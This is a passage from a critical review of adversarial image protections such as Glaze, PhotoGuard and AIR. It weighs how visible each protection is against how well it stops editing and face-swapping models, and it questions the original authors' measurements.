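Lee and colleagues say that their method is both stronger and harder to see than methods that work image by image. By these scores, this is true for PhotoGuard, but Semantic Attack is less visible than the full universal perturbation. Semantic Attack has a larger budget but leaves much of it unused, and its typical change is about 7.3 steps, compared with 8.6 for the universal perturbation.

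The fairest comparison in the table is between Semantic Attack and the data-free version of the universal perturbation, which have almost the same PSNR and LPIPS. At this roughly equal computed visibility, the data-free version disrupts the edits more. On real photographs, the full version also disrupts edits more than FastProtect, a protection that avoids a separate search for each picture. Their PSNR (29.8 and 30.0 dB) and LPIPS (both 0.38) are nearly the same, but the LPIPS between edits is 0.61 for the universal perturbation and 0.44 for FastProtect.

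People might not agree that these pairs are equally visible. The universal perturbation puts the same pattern on every picture, so it cannot avoid smooth areas such as a flat sky, and regular viewers may come to recognize it. Neither PSNR nor LPIPS measures this familiarity.

The LPIPS values are also high in absolute terms. The lowest in the table is 0.30, whereas Glaze's usual limit is 0.05 and most artists refused pictures at 0.2. The figures are not directly comparable, because the pictures differ and the versions of LPIPS may differ too. But if they are even roughly comparable, many artists would reject all five protections.

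### Protecting faces from being swapped

The face-swapping study by Lyu and colleagues tested both conditions. Their method, AIR, first changes the lighting in a portrait and then adds noise within a budget of 0.02. They compared it with two older methods, CMUA and Disrupt Attack, which used a budget of 0.05. In the user study, 72 participants rated how noticeable the artefacts were on a scale from 1 to 5.

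The test for failure used a face recognition program to compare each swapped face with 1,000 portraits. The protection succeeded if the closest portrait was not of the person whose face had gone into the swap. The table shows the results for MegaGAN, one of five face-swapping models.

| Picture | Noise budget | Ratings of 4 or 5 | Identity lost in the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 7.4% | 1.6% |
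| AIR | 0.02 | 34.5% | 79.6% |
| CMUA | 0.05 | 61.1% | 15.7% |
| Disrupt Attack | 0.05 | 74.1% | 37.5% |

AIR protected better than the two older methods and left less noticeable artefacts, so its lead does not depend on an exact match in visibility. Lowering the older methods' budgets until their images looked as good as AIR's would presumably make them even less effective. Even without the relighting, AIR's noise succeeded in 44.4% of cases at a budget of 0.02, more than either older method at 0.05.

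The ratings give less support to the claim that AIR's changes are hard to see. People rated AIR's pictures 4 or 5 nearly five times as often as the originals, although Lyu and colleagues describe the effect on image quality as minimal. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as answering "altered", d′ is about 1.0. Many of these images seem to meet the failure condition, but a substantial share of them probably do not meet a strict similarity condition.

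The question about artefacts may also miss the relighting, because a portrait lit from the left instead of the right can look flawless on its own and still be obviously different from the original. The noise budget of 0.02 doesn't limit this change, since it applies only to the noise added after the relighting. An owner who dislikes the new lighting can set the program to stay closer to typical lighting, but at the strongest such setting tested, success on MegaGAN fell from 79.6% to 66.5%.

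Total variation, one of two computed measures of image quality that Lyu and colleagues report as agreeing with their user study, agrees with it only in part. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so noisier pictures score higher. AIR has the lowest score, 47.8, which fits the study. But Disrupt Attack scores 61.0 and CMUA 156.3, although people found Disrupt Attack's artefacts more noticeable than CMUA's. Adjusting these two older methods to equal total variation would not have made them equally visible.

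Lyu and colleagues were testing their own method, as were Shan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. They chose the budgets of the older methods, redirected them at face-swapping models and added their own smoothing step, so the ratings may not describe those methods as originally published. A group with no stake in the result might have found settings that suited the older methods better. The gaps in the ratings are large enough that this may not change the ranking, but it could easily change how good the top-rated method looks.

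### Collections and kinds of picture

When a tool learns from many pictures, whether the model fails depends on the whole collection, but the artist has to accept each picture in it. The four current artists who helped test Glaze supplied between 26 and 34 works each. If an artist had a 92% chance of accepting each protected picture, independently of the others, the chance of accepting all 30 in a collection would be about 8%. The true chance is surely higher, because someone who accepts one faint texture will usually accept another. Still, an artist who rejects a few protected versions has to publish the originals, which helps the imitator, or keep those pictures offline.

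The rejected pictures may well be of a particular kind. Lyu and colleagues designed AIR's smoothing step to leave less texture in smooth areas, where it shows most. The step averages the gradient that guides the search over neighbouring pixels, which helps the perturbation to work on models it was not computed for. A neighbour at distance $D$ (the larger of its horizontal and vertical distances) gets a weight proportional to

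$$\frac{gD+1}{D+1},$$

where $g$ runs from 0 in a perfectly smooth area to 1 at the sharpest edge in the picture. At an edge all the neighbours count equally. In a smooth area the weights fall to 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Without this step, AIR's success on MegaGAN dropped from 79.6% to 16.3%.

Portraits have hair, eyes and backgrounds that can hide a strong perturbation. A flat illustration may consist almost entirely of smooth areas, so the same method would add a weaker perturbation on average and might protect the image less. Nobody seems to have tested this with people. The human results above are not broken down into flat illustrations, photographs and paintings, and Zhao and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays and aerial photographs measure only the attack's success.

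The 92% acceptance rate in the Glaze survey doesn't rule out a large difference between richly textured and flat pictures. If 90% of the pictures had been richly textured, and artists had accepted 98% of those but only 40% of the flat ones, the overall rate would still be 92%.
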